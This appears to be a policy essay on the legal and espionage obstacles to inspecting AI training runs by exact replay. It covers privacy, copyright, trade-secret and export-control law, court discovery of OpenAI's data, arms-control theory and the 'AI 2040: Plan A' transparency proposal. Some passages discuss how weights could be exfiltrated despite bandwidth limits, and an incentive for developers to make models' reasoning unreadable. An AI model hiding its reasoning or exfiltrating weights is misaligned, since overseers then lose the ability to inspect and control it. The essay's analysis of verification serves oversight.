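The law rarely bans developers outright from showing inspectors their training data, weights or code. More often it sets conditions, such as a legal ground for sharing personal data or a license for showing technology to foreigners. Some obstacles, such as having to renegotiate contracts with data suppliers, only add expense. Most of the outright bans concern foreign inspectors, and the governments that imposed them could lift them. One well-drafted statute could therefore be enough for a domestic regulator, while a rival state's inspectors would need both governments to make exceptions to several laws.

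### Personal data

Text from the web is full of names, addresses and opinions, so most training sets contain personal data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a developer needs a legal ground to share such data with anyone. It can't realistically ask millions of people for consent. A duty under EU or national law to admit inspectors is a sufficient ground, but a foreign government's demand isn't. For a voluntary inspection, the developer would have to argue that the interests the inspection serves outweigh those of the people in the data. It would have a decent case if inspectors saw only a verdict, but a much weaker one if they read whole batches of data. Sharing data about people's health, religion or politics needs a stronger justification, usually a specific law.

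Weights may count as personal data too. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, concluded that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data from it is insignificant. Regulators must judge this case by case.

Sending personal data out of the EU requires further safeguards, and letting someone outside the EU view the data remotely counts as sending it. In 2025, Ireland's regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mainly because staff in China had remote access to European users' data. The EU has approved transfers to American companies that join a certification scheme, but a US government inspectorate couldn't join it, and the EU has not given general approval for transfers to China. But the GDPR recognizes a foreign authority's demand for data if it rests on an international agreement. A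 replay in the developer's own building would probably avoid the transfer rules if only a verdict left the building.

China sets similar conditions and gives its government more control over them. A company must pass a security assessment by the national internet regulator before it sends abroad the personal data of more than a million people in a year, or anything officials class as "important data". Chinese law also forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. A treaty inspectorate may not count as a law-enforcement body, but few Chinese companies would want to risk a court case over it.

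A 2025 Justice Department rule restricts some transactions that would give Chinese companies access to large amounts of sensitive data about Americans. The rule exempts transactions that an international agreement requires or authorizes, so an AI treaty could use that exemption.

### Deletion requests and exact transcripts

The GDPR also lets people ask a company to delete their data. This conflicts with exact replay, which needs every document in its original place. Suppose 1,000 people each had one document deleted from the 300 million in OPEN-1B's collection, and those documents were scattered at random over the run's 810 segments. The chance that a given segment lost nothing would be

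(1 − 1/810)^1000 ≈ 0.29

The developer would have deleted only one document in 300,000, but it could no longer exactly replay about 71 percent of the run.

A company may refuse a request to delete data that EU or national law requires it to keep, so a statute requiring developers to keep training transcripts would largely resolve the conflict between deletion requests and inspections. Without such a statute, a developer could delete a document on request and keep its hash. Inspectors could still check the rest of the batch, but they would have to trust that the missing text was something like an old blog post and not a banned document. A privacy regulator could confirm that each deletion answered a genuine request.

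### Copyright and data contracts

Replay copies the training data onto more machines, and copyright law restricts copying. Public authorities usually have an exception. EU law lets member states allow copying for public security and for administrative or judicial proceedings. In China, state bodies may make reasonable use of published works in their official duties. In Britain, copying that an Act of Parliament specifically authorizes doesn't infringe copyright. A developer in the United States would probably have to rely on fair use, a defense that courts apply case by case. The developer should have a good argument, since inspectors' temporary copies don't compete with the originals, but courts don't seem to have tested it.

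A developer is in a more awkward legal position if its own copies of the data were unlawful. In June 2025, an American judge ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion and destroy the pirated files. A developer whose transcript included such files could not both honor a settlement like this and keep the transcript complete. Developers may also fear that inspectors' findings will reach lawyers for authors and publishers.

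Developers license other data from publishers, archives and specialist firms. Most of these contracts are secret, but commercial confidentiality clauses typically forbid showing material to third parties unless the law requires it. A compulsory inspection by a domestic regulator would usually fit that exception. A voluntary inspection wouldn't, and a foreign state's demand might not either. The developer would owe damages for a breach, so the obstacle is financial. New contracts could permit inspection for little extra money, but suppliers with existing contracts could charge for agreeing to add that permission.

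### Trade secrets

A trade secret keeps its legal protection only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Showing it to inspectors doesn't end that protection if they have a duty of confidentiality, but it can if they don't.

*Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) concerned research data on pesticides that Monsanto had given the US Environmental Protection Agency. The agency wanted to disclose some of the data and to use the data when it assessed competitors' products. The US Supreme Court held that Monsanto could have a claim to compensation for data it submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the law promised confidentiality, but not for data it submitted when the law made no such promise. A developer should therefore insist on a statutory promise of confidentiality before any inspection begins.

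The promise also needs a penalty for breaking it. A US federal employee who leaks trade secrets can go to prison for up to a year, but an international inspector with immunity might face no comparable penalty. If a treaty forced a developer to disclose a secret, courts would probably still protect it against other companies, because the developer had no choice. That protection would help little against a company in a country whose courts ignored it.

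### US export controls

If a developer in California shows controlled source code to a visiting Chinese inspector, US law treats this as an export to China, known as a deemed export, even if the code never leaves the country. Letting the inspector look at a screen is enough if it reveals the technology. Someone who willfully breaks these rules can go to prison for up to 20 years.

Whether the developer needs an export license depends largely on whether the government has put the technology on a control list. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 added the weights of the most advanced unpublished models to the list. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), applications to export them to countries such as China would have been subject to a presumption of denial.

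The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. A year later, Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), concluded that the rule was still legally in effect (*U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2026). The law firm Pillsbury (2026) therefore warned exporters of weights to keep assessing their legal risk, since the government has five years to bring a case.

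A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 reverses the Diffusion Rule, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026) and Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026). The control on weights was part of the Diffusion Rule, so it has presumably ended too. But the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, doesn't mention weights in its official announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which discusses chips and servers. A developer would want the Bureau to confirm in writing that the control has ended before giving a foreign inspector access to a checkpoint.

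Even if weights are no longer on the list, the government can control one company's models by letter. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a letter sent to Anthropic on June 12, 2026, which required a license before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States, could access its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic couldn't separate out foreign users at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. DW reported that the government lifted the controls about three weeks later. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's statement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, explicitly included deemed exports.

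Mayer Brown considers the legal grounds novel. The Commerce Department had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology, and it had advised for years that using software remotely was not an export. One Anthropic customer sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers, but the withdrawal of the letter may have left that question open. A government willing to cut off a company's own engineers would surely do the same to a foreign inspector.

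It is unclear how these rules apply to the sealed replay room. In Cankaya's design, the inspector's cluster receives the weights unencrypted, but no person can read them. The developer could argue that it has revealed nothing to a foreign person, but the government could reply that a foreign state's machine now holds the model. It would be unwise to build the room without a ruling on this.

The November rule could also restrict the replay machines. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China. The rule also requires a license to send such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American-owned users. A neutral cluster in Singapore that used NVIDIA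 chips to check Chinese training runs might therefore need US permission both to receive the chips and to use them.

### China's draft controls

On October 16, 2026, China published a draft that would ban the export of 14 more technologies and restrict the export of another 26. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that 23 of the 40 concern AI. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* explains that companies cannot export banned technologies and need a license to export restricted ones.

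The proposed ban covers the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data. It also covers AI agents that serve national defense, core government work or critical information systems. An industry researcher quoted by Global Times says the draft bans "core" large models and restricts "important" ones. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) likewise identifies the leading models as the target. A foreign inspector would most want to check these same models.

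China's draft AI export rules exempt technology that is already public. This helps with the country's many open-weight models, but replay also needs the training data and code, which developers often keep secret. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not giving foreigners access through an API. Tech Policy Press makes a similar distinction for American models, whose capabilities foreign users can access while the weights stay in the United States. A replay verdict gives the inspector neither the weights nor access to the model's capabilities.

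| What a foreign inspector receives | US law | China's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes and a verdict | Very probably not an export | Very probably not covered |
| Use of the model through a programming interface | Traditionally not an export, though the government claimed otherwise in June 2026 | Excluded |
| A view of secret code or methods | An export if it reveals controlled technology | License needed for restricted technology; banned for the most sensitive |
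| Weights on the inspector's own machine, inside the country | Unclear | Unclear |

China's regulations define a technology export as a transfer abroad through trade, investment, or economic and technical cooperation. An inspection doesn't clearly fit any of these, so the Chinese government would have a lot of freedom to permit or block it.

### What EU inspectors can already demand

The EU's AI Act gives regulators some of the powers a replay would need. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to give the EU's AI Office information about their training data on request, including where it came from and how they filtered it. Guo, Paverd and colleagues point out in *VerifiableFL* (2024) that developers make such claims without proof, so people have to rely on the developer's reputation.

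Under Article 92 of the Act, the European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can do this when the developer's documents don't establish compliance, or to investigate serious risks across the EU. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. The Commission has been able to enforce these powers since August 2, 2026. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

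This wording is probably broad enough to cover a replay, although Article 92 doesn't mention re-running training, and the Commission is not known to have tried it. The Act also has large gaps. It doesn't apply to AI used only for military or national security purposes, and it excludes research and development on models before their release, which could exempt many training runs while they are under way. But developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ training operations, so it should at least know that the largest runs exist. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

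The Act's confidentiality rules let officials request only the data they strictly need, and require them and their experts to protect trade secrets and source code. They must also keep the material secure and delete it once they no longer need it. These rules would suit a domestic replay inspection well, but the Act gives no access to inspectors from a rival state.

### How lawyers inspected OpenAI's training data

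Courts have already made AI developers show secret files to their opponents in lawsuits. In 2024, Sarah Silverman and other authors were suing OpenAI in California for training on their books. Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024) reports that the two sides negotiated terms for examining OpenAI's training data and a magistrate judge adopted them. Futurism notes that OpenAI had never before let outsiders see this data.

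Advanced Television's *OpenAI has to open training data* (2024) gives the main terms. The authors' lawyers and experts would use a computer at OpenAI's San Francisco office that had no internet or network connection. They would have to show identification and sign a visitors' log and a nondisclosure agreement. They could write notes by hand or on a second computer that OpenAI supplied, but couldn't copy any training data into their notes. They couldn't bring their own electronics. According to TechStory, OpenAI would supervise the transfer of the notes to another device at the end of each day.

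Other courts have taken similar precautions. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) describes a case in which a judge ordered a developer to hand over a training dataset and told the parties to file their security plan under seal. In the *New York Times*' suit against OpenAI, the court allowed inspection of ChatGPT's source code only in a secure room with no internet connection.

These arrangements resemble a managed-access visit, except that a judge could force the developer to cooperate, settle arguments and punish anyone who leaked. Serious disputes still arose. In November 2024, OpenAI engineers accidentally erased search results that the *Times*' side had stored on a machine OpenAI provided. The engineers recovered much of the material, but not its folder structure or file names. The *Times*' lawyers said their team had to redo a week's work, though they did not accuse OpenAI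 of erasing the results on purpose. Replay inspectors working on a developer's machines could face the same problem, so the two sides should store a sealed copy of any intermediate results.

Some of the data no longer existed. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025), a website that follows AI lawsuits, quotes a letter in which OpenAI's lawyer said the company had stopped using two collections of books after training GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. OpenAI deleted them in mid-2022, more than a year before the Authors Guild sued. The authors' lawyers suspected an attempt to destroy evidence, and LegalReader reports that the court ordered OpenAI to hand over documents that could show its motive. If OpenAI had committed to hashes during training, they would have shown which files were missing but could not have restored them, so a duty to keep the files has to start before training does.

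The courts also had to choose between preserving evidence and protecting privacy. OpenAI's deletion of ChatGPT conversations first came up in January 2025, according to Magistrate Judge Ona Wang's order in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025). In May, Wang ordered the company to keep conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had asked it to delete. Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. He accepted that some users might want to delete conversations because they were infringing copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). The duty to keep new conversations ended that September.

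Wang later ordered OpenAI, over its privacy objections, to produce a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. The law firm Anderson Kill notes that the sample excluded temporary and deleted chats. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025) describes a growing tension between transparency and privacy in these orders. The court addressed both concerns with sampling, anonymization and an end date, and a replay agreement could use all three. But removing names from training data would change the tokens and make exact replay impossible, so anonymization would help only with data that people read.

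### What a treaty or statute would have to add

The most useful addition to the law would be a duty for developers to keep training transcripts and admit inspectors. This would give developers a legal basis for sharing personal data and refusing some deletion requests, and it would satisfy the clauses in data contracts that allow disclosures required by law. In the United States, the law would also need a procedure for developers that refuse entry, because the Constitution limits searches. When Congress implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1998, it required the government to get a warrant if a site's owner didn't consent to an inspection.

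Developers would also want immunity from claims and penalties for disclosures the agreement requires. US export regulations already exempt technology that foreign inspectors see or hear about during a chemical weapons inspection, as long as business secrets stay protected. A similar exemption for AI could remove the threat of a deemed-export charge. It is harder to decide what should happen if inspectors find pirated books in the training data. Developers would resist inspection if inspectors could pass the evidence to publishers, but forbidding this would help conceal an infringement. It seems better to let inspectors' evidence be used only to enforce the agreement, provided that publishers keep their ordinary right to demand the same data in court.

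Someone would have to compensate developers for leaks. The OPCW isn't liable when its inspectors leak a secret, and a developer would have trouble suing a foreign state. The 1998 American law therefore lets companies sue the US government for losses that the international inspectors cause. The EU must also pay for damage done by its own institutions. In 1985, its top court held the Commission liable for half the losses of Stanley Adams, an informant whose identity the Commission had failed to protect. An AI treaty could have the developer's own government pay first, then claim the money from the state whose inspectors caused the leak. The developer would still have to prove that there was a leak, which would be hardest if the secret was a training method.

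Some data can't lawfully go into the replay room. A government model may have been trained on classified documents that no one can legally put on a foreign machine. Data scraped from the web can also contain images of child sexual abuse, which developers have to remove as soon as they find them. In 2023, Stanford researchers found more than 1,000 such images in LAION-5B, a widely used public dataset.

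An agreement couldn't simply let developers withhold a small share of the data. If inspectors couldn't see 1 percent of the documents, and those were scattered at random, a batch of 3,500 documents would contain about 35 of them, and practically no batch could be replayed exactly. A developer that knew in advance which documents were restricted could train on them in a few declared segments, which inspectors would check by weaker methods. Those segments would be an obvious place to hide a violation, so the agreement would have to limit their number and how much the weights could change during them.

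## When does fear of espionage make developers and states refuse?

A state may refuse even a legally permitted inspection because it expects to lose more from spying than it would gain from the agreement. Arms control has often failed for this reason. In AI, a leading state would usually need stronger protection for its secrets than one that is catching up, though the state that is behind may have other things to hide.

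### The transparency-security trade-off

Rival states could both save money by agreeing to limit weapons. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states refuse because inspectors, besides checking compliance, would learn things that could help the inspectors' own government in a war or an arms race. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete because a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go anywhere.

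The argument's assumptions are that more access makes cheating easier to detect but also reveals other secrets, and that the inspecting state can't credibly promise not to exploit those secrets. An agreement is then possible only if some level of access is high enough to deter cheating and low enough that the inspecting state would still rather keep the agreement than use what it learns.

Coe and Vaynman express this in a mathematical model. Leaving out a small discount for delay, a state will not cheat secretly if

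[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

where λ is the chance that a short period of secret arming succeeds, τ is the chance that monitors detect an attempt that has not yet succeeded, S is the value of the agreement that a cheat would lose, G is what the cheat would gain by succeeding, and k is the cost of arming. Suppose λ is 0.1, S is 10, G is 50 and k is 1. Monitors then need at least a one-in-three chance of detecting the attempt. If success were worth 80 instead of 50, they would need a two-in-three chance. AI could be an extreme case, because a few months of undeclared training might give a state a lasting advantage.

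The model also predicts that inspections need to be most intrusive for activities that are small, quick or hard to tell apart from civilian work. Inspections are riskier where a state keeps unrelated secrets in the same place. AI data centers are large and slow to build, but a forbidden training run looks much like a permitted one from outside, and the code an inspector needs to check may contain the developer's best methods. AI is useful for almost everything, and Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that states want to limit military competition without giving up valuable civilian uses.

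### The historical evidence

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could check compliance without inspections. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, and checking them would have required inspectors, whom Britain refused to admit.

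Cold War arms talks followed a similar pattern. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972, after satellites could count missile silos. Satellites could not reliably track the mobile missiles covered by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realized it couldn't accept them at its own sites. It later proposed intrusive access to a single production facility, with a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Coe and Vaynman credit this narrower approach with making the treaty possible.

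Their most troubling case is Iraq, which had suspended its forbidden weapons programs by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors. It mostly obstructed them at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that had concealed the weapons programs. That office also guarded Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Replay inspections could repeat this mistake, because Shavit's design treats a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt. That makes sense only if the inspection is safe enough for an honest developer to accept.

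The three cases explain persuasively why particular negotiations failed, but they are weaker evidence of how often the trade-off is decisive. Coe and Vaynman calculate that these arms races account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries, but that doesn't mean better inspection methods would have prevented the spending. Records of what Soviet leaders thought are also much thinner than records of what American leaders thought.

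### What else stops arms control

Some critics think the trade-off matters less than the rivals' intentions. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group skeptical of arms control, argues that hostile states won't limit weapons they consider critical to their goals. It adds that Washington tends to overlook violations to keep an agreement alive. Coe and Vaynman answer the point about intentions by arguing that good monitoring makes trust unnecessary, because the other side can respond as soon as it detects cheating. But even a perfect replay facility would achieve little if nobody acted on a failed check, so the criticism about weak enforcement seems stronger.

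Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* makes the related point that both sides must be open to a deal before anyone can usefully work out how to verify it. States may also negotiate for advantage. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the Nixon administration pursued several aims at once in the 1972 treaty on missile defenses. Coe and Vaynman reply that even a state that wants superiority should prefer to get it cheaply. They are right, but a front-runner that expects to win an AI race may doubt that any agreement could give it as much.

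Domestic politics matter too. Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control divides politicians mainly because the trade-off makes adequate monitoring unacceptable. Vaynman gives politics a larger role in her later book. She argues that uncertainty caused by leadership changes or unrest can make agreements possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026).

### A simple test for joining

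A party should join an inspection agreement if

B > C + pL

where B is its gain from the other side's restraint, minus whatever it gives up by restraining itself. C is the cost of hosting inspections, p is the chance that they leak its secrets, and L is what it would lose from a leak. This leaves out much of Coe and Vaynman's model, but it makes the main disagreements easier to see.

Suppose a leader and a follower each lose 5 by hosting inspections. The leader gains 30 from the agreement and would lose 100 from a leak. The follower gains 40 from the agreement, because it fears falling further behind, and would lose only 40 from a leak. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

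| Situation | Leader's gain | Leader's expected cost | Follower's gain | Follower's expected cost | Who joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent chance of a leak | 30 | 35 | 40 | 17 | Only the follower |
| 10 percent chance of a leak | 30 | 15 | 40 | 9 | Both |
| Slower race, 30 percent chance of a leak | 25 | 23 | 33 | 12 | Both |
| 10 percent chance of a leak, but the follower is hiding smuggled chips | 30 | 15 | 40 | 49 | Only the leader |

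A party can accept at most a (B − C)/L chance of a leak, which is 25 percent for the leader and about 88 percent for the follower. Better security therefore matters most for persuading the leader. It has to keep the total chance of a leak low over the whole agreement, because five inspections that each had a 10 percent chance of a leak would have a 41 percent chance of at least one, and the leader would refuse again.

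A slower race has a less certain effect. Under the table's assumptions, it reduces the losses from a leak by 40 percent, because a stolen method no longer decides who wins, but reduces the gains from restraint by only about a sixth. If the gains also fell by 40 percent, the leader would gain 18 but expect to lose 23, and would refuse.

The last row adds an 80 percent chance that inspectors discover the follower's smuggled chips, in which case the follower loses 50. Preventing leaks doesn't help much here, because the follower fears that inspectors will find the chips, which is likely even if the inspection works properly.

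The leader should also count only the risk that inspections add. If a rival already had a 40 percent chance of stealing the same secrets by other means, an independent 30 percent chance from inspections would raise the total to 58 percent. With that 18-point increase, the leader's expected cost would be 23, so it should join. A developer with poor security therefore has less reason to refuse than one with excellent security, although it may not know or admit how poor its security is.

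### What the leader fears

In 2026, the United States has a modest lead over China in AI. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in January that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. In July, the essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* put the American lead at perhaps eight months. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told Lawfare in August that it was about six.

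With a lead this short, American developers have less to lose from a leak if their rivals will soon catch up anyway, and they have more to gain from Chinese restraint. But if AI research is about to speed up sharply, even a six-month lead could be decisive, and a leaked method could let rivals catch up.

American developers also have recent evidence that people try to steal their secrets. In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and supercomputers to benefit China. He had legitimate access, as an inspector would, and copied the files to a personal account.

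A rival can copy some of a model's abilities, though not its weights or training code, by training another model on its outputs. This is called distillation. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had distilled its models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. These are the companies' own allegations. Still, secrets can leak through ordinary use of a model, which makes the added risk from a well-guarded replay look smaller.

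### What the follower fears

Many Chinese developers publish their weights, so they have less to lose from weight theft, but they usually keep their training data and parts of their training code secret. They may also have unpublished checkpoints or models. China's draft export controls on its leading models suggest that the government thinks the country has valuable AI secrets.

A follower may also fear that inspectors will discover how weak it is. In the early 1930s, the British Admiralty opposed inspections partly because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. Ministers feared that France would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it if the shortage came to light. A state that boasts about its AI might similarly want to hide that it has few working chips or that its best run failed. Revealing this could encourage a rival to race ahead instead of cooperating.

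Replay could also confirm accusations that a trailing developer has denied. If a batch contained many of Claude's answers, an inspector who could search the data would have good evidence of distillation, although some AI-generated text gets into training data from the web. Exact replay can also reveal which chips the developer used. In December 2025, American prosecutors announced that they had broken up a network accused of exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of NVIDIA's H100 and H200 chips, some of them to China. A Chinese developer that had used illegally exported chips would have a reason to refuse a replay, even if its training complied with the AI agreement.

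Military work is another problem for both sides, because inspectors might learn about it from the training data or the tests a developer runs. In June 2025, Reuters reported a senior American official's allegations that DeepSeek was helping China's military and had tried to use shell companies to evade chip controls. NVIDIA said its review indicated that DeepSeek had used chips it acquired lawfully. On the American side, the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each in July 2025.

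An agreement could promise that nobody will use inspection evidence to enforce export controls or punish distillation. Chinese developers might doubt the promise, since the inspecting government could act on what it learned and claim another source. A narrow verdict, such as "this run stayed under the computing limit", is safer for developers because it needn't reveal which chips they used or whose text they trained on.

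### Companies and governments want different things

Companies worry about domestic rivals as well as foreign ones. OpenAI may lose a great deal if its method reaches Anthropic, even though the American government loses little. In August 2025, for example, xAI sued a former engineer whom it accused of taking confidential files before accepting a job at OpenAI. An inspection run entirely by the US government would still risk exposing a company's secrets to a rival if the government's experts later worked for one.

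A company also gets only part of the benefit. If China's restraint were worth 30 to the United States, one American developer's share might be 5, but that developer would bear most of the loss from a leak. It would rationally refuse an inspection that the country should accept, so the government would have to compel the company or pay it.

Sometimes a company wants an agreement more than its government does. A slowdown that also binds competitors can relieve a developer of the pressure to cut corners. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that OpenAI and Anthropic had broadly endorsed the July 2026 employee petition to give government the power to slow AI development. A Chinese developer might want a favorable verdict from inspectors to reassure foreign customers, even if its government objected to the inspectors being foreign.

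Governments also need their own estimate of how much harm a leak would do. Before the INF Treaty, Soviet leaders concluded that their military's objections to inspections were more about hiding waste and incompetence than protecting Soviet power. An AI company could likewise exaggerate the value of its secrets to avoid regulation or embarrassment.

### Publishing the research instead

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project released *AI 2040: Plan A*, a detailed scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. Under the plan, developers would publish nearly all their AI research, a policy the project calls total research transparency.

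Under the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, companies would train models in special data centers, with auditors and monitoring equipment from both countries. Code, experiments and the models' written reasoning would be open to the public, and anyone could buy computing time at these centers to run their own tests. Weights, some datasets and some settings would stay in a database that no person could read directly.

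To protect the weights, the data centers would send out only about one megabyte per second, and everything sent would also go into a public database. At that speed, someone could still send out the 2 TB of weights in a trillion-weight model in about 23 days. These measures would protect the weights only if models were much larger by then or someone noticed the weights hidden in the public database.

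The project mainly argues that outsiders could check companies' safety claims and help governments make better rules. It also argues that secrecy drives the race, because companies compete to find better methods when they can keep them from one another. For example, many researchers want models to reason in readable text, but each company has an incentive to develop unreadable reasoning in case a rival does it first. If everyone had to publish their methods at once, a company would gain little by starting this work and could see that its rivals hadn't started either. This is plausible, though the first company to use a published method might still profit while others caught up.

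The plan also compares alternatives that keep more secrets. It guesses that total transparency would leak about 67 percent of algorithmic progress to hidden projects, rather than all of it, because some progress, such as large datasets, is harder to pass on. If researchers and auditors worked inside a guarded boundary but could go home, about 47 percent would leak, mostly through what they remember. If they had to stay inside and could not communicate with anyone outside, about 14 percent would still leak. These estimates are very rough, and the people who made them say they are not security experts. But if nearly half of the progress would leak from a guarded site whose staff can go home, publishing everything gives up less secrecy than it first appears to.

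Publishing the code would make replay much easier, because inspectors could read and even memorize it without stealing anything. The replay room would then mainly have to protect weights and some data.

### Support for the plan and objections to it

A METR employee, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, says the plan would make governing AI much simpler. Outside evaluators now have to justify each question to a company in advance, so they can easily miss risks that nobody has thought of. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak also praised the plan's emphasis on transparency.

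The METR employee concedes that the plan would wipe out companies' extremely valuable intellectual property and much of the American lead, and thinks a more limited system of outside auditing is more likely. The plan also predicts opposition from leading companies and much of the US executive branch. With the invented numbers used above, a 67 percent leak would raise the leader's expected loss to 72, against a gain of 30. The leader should accept only if ending the race were worth far more than 30 or made the lost secrets much less valuable. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that Kokotajlo gives the plan, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening.

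Tom Davidson's objections in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* concern what would happen if the agreement collapsed. Developers would have published dangerous methods that the agreement then banned, so a state that broke the agreement could start using them almost immediately. More countries and companies could also attempt this. Davidson worries that China would be in a much stronger position than today because it would have caught up in methods and computing power. He still sympathizes with the plan's basic logic, and thinks the plan reduces the risk of losing control of AI by more than it raises the chance of Chinese dominance.

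Published methods would also reach projects hidden from inspectors, and nobody could withdraw a method that turned out to be dangerous. *Additional Research for Plan A* includes an estimate that China could secretly divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power before an agreement began. In a reply there, one of the plan's authors argues that methods spread to hidden projects but computing power doesn't. The plan therefore lets legitimate developers use more chips while restricting new methods. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports a calculation that a project with about 1.5 percent of the chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That estimate depends heavily on how much better the project's methods became, and publication would improve them.

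The United States and China may not agree on who needs the deal. Astral Codex Ten expects China to welcome an enforced tie because it is losing. *Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that China thinks it is losing, since it leads in batteries, robots, electricity and many other industries. Kokotajlo replies that if China were catching up, the United States would have more reason to want an agreement.

### Bargains that might satisfy both sides

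States could try several ways to make inspections acceptable without publishing everything.

| Bargain | How it helps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Equal exposure | Each side can retaliate if the other steals | The leader has more to lose |
| Delayed inspection | Old secrets are worth less | Inspectors may find cheating too late |
| Less sensitive checks first | Both sides can test the safeguards cheaply | Early checks may miss important violations |
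| Compensation | The side that gains more can pay the other | The sides may disagree about what the secrets are worth |

Equal exposure usually means the same number of inspections under the same rules. Coe and Vaynman show in their appendix that the trade-off remains when each side can inspect the other. With the numbers above, the leader would still expect to lose 30 from leaks under equal rules, and the follower 12. Both would expect to lose 10 if the leader faced a 10 percent chance of a leak and the follower 25 percent, but the follower would probably see that as an insult. It seems better to give both sides the security the leader needs.

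Delaying inspections could help more. If a secret's value halves every six months, inspecting a run a year later reduces the leader's possible loss from 100 to 25 and its expected cost from 35 to 12.5. The hashes handed over during training would prevent the developer from rewriting its records in the meantime. Delay works well for rules whose violation does gradual harm, but badly if a few months of cheating could decide the race. The agreement could reduce that risk with immediate checks that reveal less, such as counting chips and measuring their power use.

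The INF Treaty and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran are good precedents for starting with less sensitive checks. The Iran agreement gave inspectors extensive access to reactors and centrifuge plants but not to military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Coe and Vaynman argue that demanding perfect access would probably have prevented that agreement. For AI, the two sides could first count chips, then replay a public run and an obsolete secret one, and only later a recent one. Each step would give them evidence about how likely a leak is. But an AI agreement might not last long enough to reach the important runs, since the United States left the Iran agreement after only three years.

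Compensation can work when one side gains much more than it risks. In the first row of the participation table, the leader is 5 short of joining and the follower has 23 to spare, so the follower could offer something worth between 5 and 23. China might offer better access to rare earths or industrial equipment. The United States could relax chip controls or waive penalties for past smuggling if those were keeping China from joining. Compensating a side for participating would be safer than compensating it for leaks, which are hard to prove.

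Payments may not resolve the dispute over which country leads in AI. According to Mowshowitz, some critics believe that China would accept equality with the United States in AI but not permanent second place, and that the United States would insist on staying ahead. If both claims are true, the two countries might not agree to inspections even if better security made them safe enough for each side.
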